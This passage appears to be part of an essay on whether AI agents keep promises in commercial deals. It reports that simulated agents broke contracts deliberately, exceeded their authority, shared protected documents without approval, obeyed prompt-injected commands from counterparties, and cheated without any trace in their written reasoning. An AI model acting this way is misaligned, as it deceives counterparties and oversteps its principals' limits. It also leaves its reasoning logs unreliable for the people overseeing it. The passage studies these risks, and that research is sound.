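*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,159 adults and 4,068 agents running on four models punished unfairness. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another and could give up some of their own points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as punishing took more of their own points. The agents rarely punished an equal split but usually punished a split of 16 to 14, and greater inequality made little further difference. The number of points they had to give up also affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

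In ContractSim, the caterers played by Claude often broke their contracts deliberately. This suggests that models are less indifferent to cost when keeping their own promises than when enforcing norms against others, so they may be less reliable partners than their enforcement of norms implies. People often show the same difference.

In the punishment experiment, asking participants to report their emotions made both people and models punish more, and the effect was larger for three of the four models than for people. If researchers study guilt by asking an agent how it would feel about breaking a promise, the question might similarly change whether the agent breaks it.

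A model can match people's average behaviour without making decisions as people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and chose a version of Llama 4 for closer study because its results came nearest to people's. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had.

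On a grid where each player had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. In a less regular network, the agents varied almost as much as people did, so the narrow spread isn't a fixed property of the model. The players made no promises here either, but people and agents could differ in similar ways when keeping promises. For example, both might keep 75% of their promises overall, while the agents broke nearly all of those that nobody could check.

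### Promising on someone else's behalf

The remaining differences come from the agent's position, and the case for them rests more on argument than on direct comparisons with people.

The caterer's agent makes a promise that the caterer has to pay for, and the caterer keeps whatever a breach saves. A human employee is in a similar position, but she can object, resign or warn the customer. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* (on research published in 2025) reports that language models carried out fully unethical instructions more often than people did. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which all have successors now. It also reports that more than 80% of people cheated when they could give the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to specify rules. "Maximise profit" is a goal of this kind, so a caterer could benefit from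 a breach without telling its agent to commit one.

An agent can also fail its principal in ways that harm the counterparty. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reports results for 17 freely downloadable models on SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests an agent's duties to the person it bargains for. Across all models, 48% of the agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. If the caterer's agent agreed to 100 meals without authority, the caterer might refuse to cook them. The customer would see a broken promise, although the agent may have intended to keep it.

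The benchmark doesn't test whether agents keep promises to a counterparty. An agent that often exceeds its authority may have misunderstood its instructions, so it isn't necessarily more honest with customers than an obedient one.

### Instructions that change after the promise

A firm can replace an AI agent's instructions after the agent makes a promise but before it has to keep it. A human employee can also receive new orders, but she remembers what she promised and may feel bound by it. An LLM agent may start its next task with only the record of the promise that the firm chooses to include.

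In Liu's benchmark, the principal sometimes set a stricter limit partway through a negotiation. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 13% satisfied the old limit but not the new one. Agents therefore don't always adopt new instructions fully. But these changes came before there was a deal, so the results don't show what an agent would do if its principal told it to abandon a promise.

ContractSim gives some idea of how much a change could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90% of its contracts as a customer under instructions to maximise its own utility, and no more than 13.1% when the instructions also prohibited violations. Suppose a firm shows its counterparty the prohibition before signing and then secretly deletes it in one deal out of five. If the agent behaved as it did in the simulation, the overall breach rate could be as high as

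0.8 × 13.1% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 28.5%.

The counterparty would have tested the same model and still expected less than half as many breaches.

The counterparty may also be able to change an agent's instructions. Liu's simulated counterparties sometimes hid a command in an ordinary message (*prompt injection*). Depending on the model, agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of those negotiations. A supplier could use prompt injection to persuade a customer's agent that the contract no longer requires a full delivery. People fall for false claims too, but they rarely mistake a sentence in a supplier's email for an order from their own employer.

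### Many copies of one agent

Suppose 5% of human caterers would cheat if nobody could find out. A customer who deals with 100 of them can expect about five to cheat. Suppose instead that all 100 caterers use the same AI agent, and there is a 5% chance that this agent cheats in such cases. The expected number of cheats is still five, but the customer will face either none or 100, and can't reduce the risk by using more caterers.

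Real copies would be slightly less uniform, because their principals would give them different instructions and the same model can behave differently from one role to another. The narrow spread that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found on the grid is only indirect evidence that copies share a disposition. The Volunteer's Dilemma is a closer example. Nearly every Llama agent promised to volunteer and then didn't, which left all of them worse off.

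Dishonesty is also easier to discover when an agent has many copies. If each hidden breach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered, a caterer who breaches once runs almost no risk. Across 1,000 independent breaches by copies of one agent, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Customers could then distrust every copy. That risk gives the company that built the agent a reason to make it honest, but it deters a copy only if it cares what happens to the others. One copy's clean record could also reassure another's customers if both run under similar instructions.

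### Reasoning that somebody can read

A person can plan a breach without leaving any trace of the plan, whereas an agent that reasons in writing may leave one in its log. Liu and colleagues used such logs in their punishment study and found that DeepSeek-R1 referred to emotions more often than people did when explaining decisions, and to fairness less often.

Written reasoning may not reveal what caused a decision, though. The steered version of Claude, for example, cheated without any sign of desperation in its text. Logs also belong to the principal, like the caterer's invoices, and the principal could edit them before showing them to anyone, so a log helps the customer only if someone the customer trusts can get the original.

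### Agents that read each other's code

Another possible difference, which could favour AI agents, is that one program can read another's code to check whether it will keep a commitment, whereas nobody can read a person's mind. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004, using games in which players submit programs that see each other's code before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

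*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose an honest deal earns each side 10, cheating an honest partner earns 30, and both sides earn nothing if both cheat. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 10 each. If one player substitutes a program that cheats, the other's CliqueBot sees different code and defects, so the cheating player earns nothing at best.

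As in the theorem by Sajja and colleagues, this works even when a breach can't be detected. The theorem had to assume that agents are resolute, and a program meets that assumption because it does what its code specifies even when cheating would bring a better outcome.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so renaming a single variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. A later program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), avoids this problem by searching for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

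DupocBot is a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of it cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. A short enough proof of it would make it true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

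In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies these ideas to disputes over how to divide something. In his model, two agents can make commitments in stages before they bargain. An agent might first bind itself to treat both sides impartially, then wait to learn more before settling on a complete program. The program can also depend on the other agent's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

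That example also shows that credible commitment is different from honesty. An agent that can prove it will deliver 100 meals could use the same ability to prove that it will walk away unless it gets nearly all the gains from a deal. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, there is no deal. DiGiovanni's model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it describes what agents could do once the problem of hidden breaches was solved, but not how to solve it.

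### What present systems lack

Language models can already read short programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code.

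In the catering example, honesty would be more profitable if customers judged honest and dishonest programs correctly 88% of the time. An honest caterer would earn 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 on average, and a cheat 0.12 × 30 = 3.6. But these strategies weren't written to fool a reader, as a dishonest caterer's program would be. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, and told some of the agents to use deception. Those agents did not earn much more than their opponents, which is mildly encouraging, though all the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2.

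The agents that negotiate and perform contracts are a much harder case. Their behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can yet tell from those weights whether a model will keep a promise. Many companies also keep their weights secret. Even with full access to them, the customer would also need to know the agent's instructions, tools and memory, and to be sure that the caterer will run the version the customer inspected.

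Partial information may still help. Duclaux and colleagues model agents that have only a belief about the other agent's program, perhaps from asking it questions or knowing which company built it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation. But the information has to depend on what the agent will do. If a customer knows only which model the caterer uses, and the caterer can make that model cheat by changing a hidden instruction, the customer sees the same thing whether or not the caterer plans to cheat.

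Agents could avoid some of these problems by using a short program that both sides can read to carry out the deal. The caterer's program might order organic vegetables from a named supplier whenever the customer's payment arrives. The customer would no longer have to trust the language model that negotiated the deal, but would still have to trust the supplier to send organic vegetables and the caterer's staff to cook with them.
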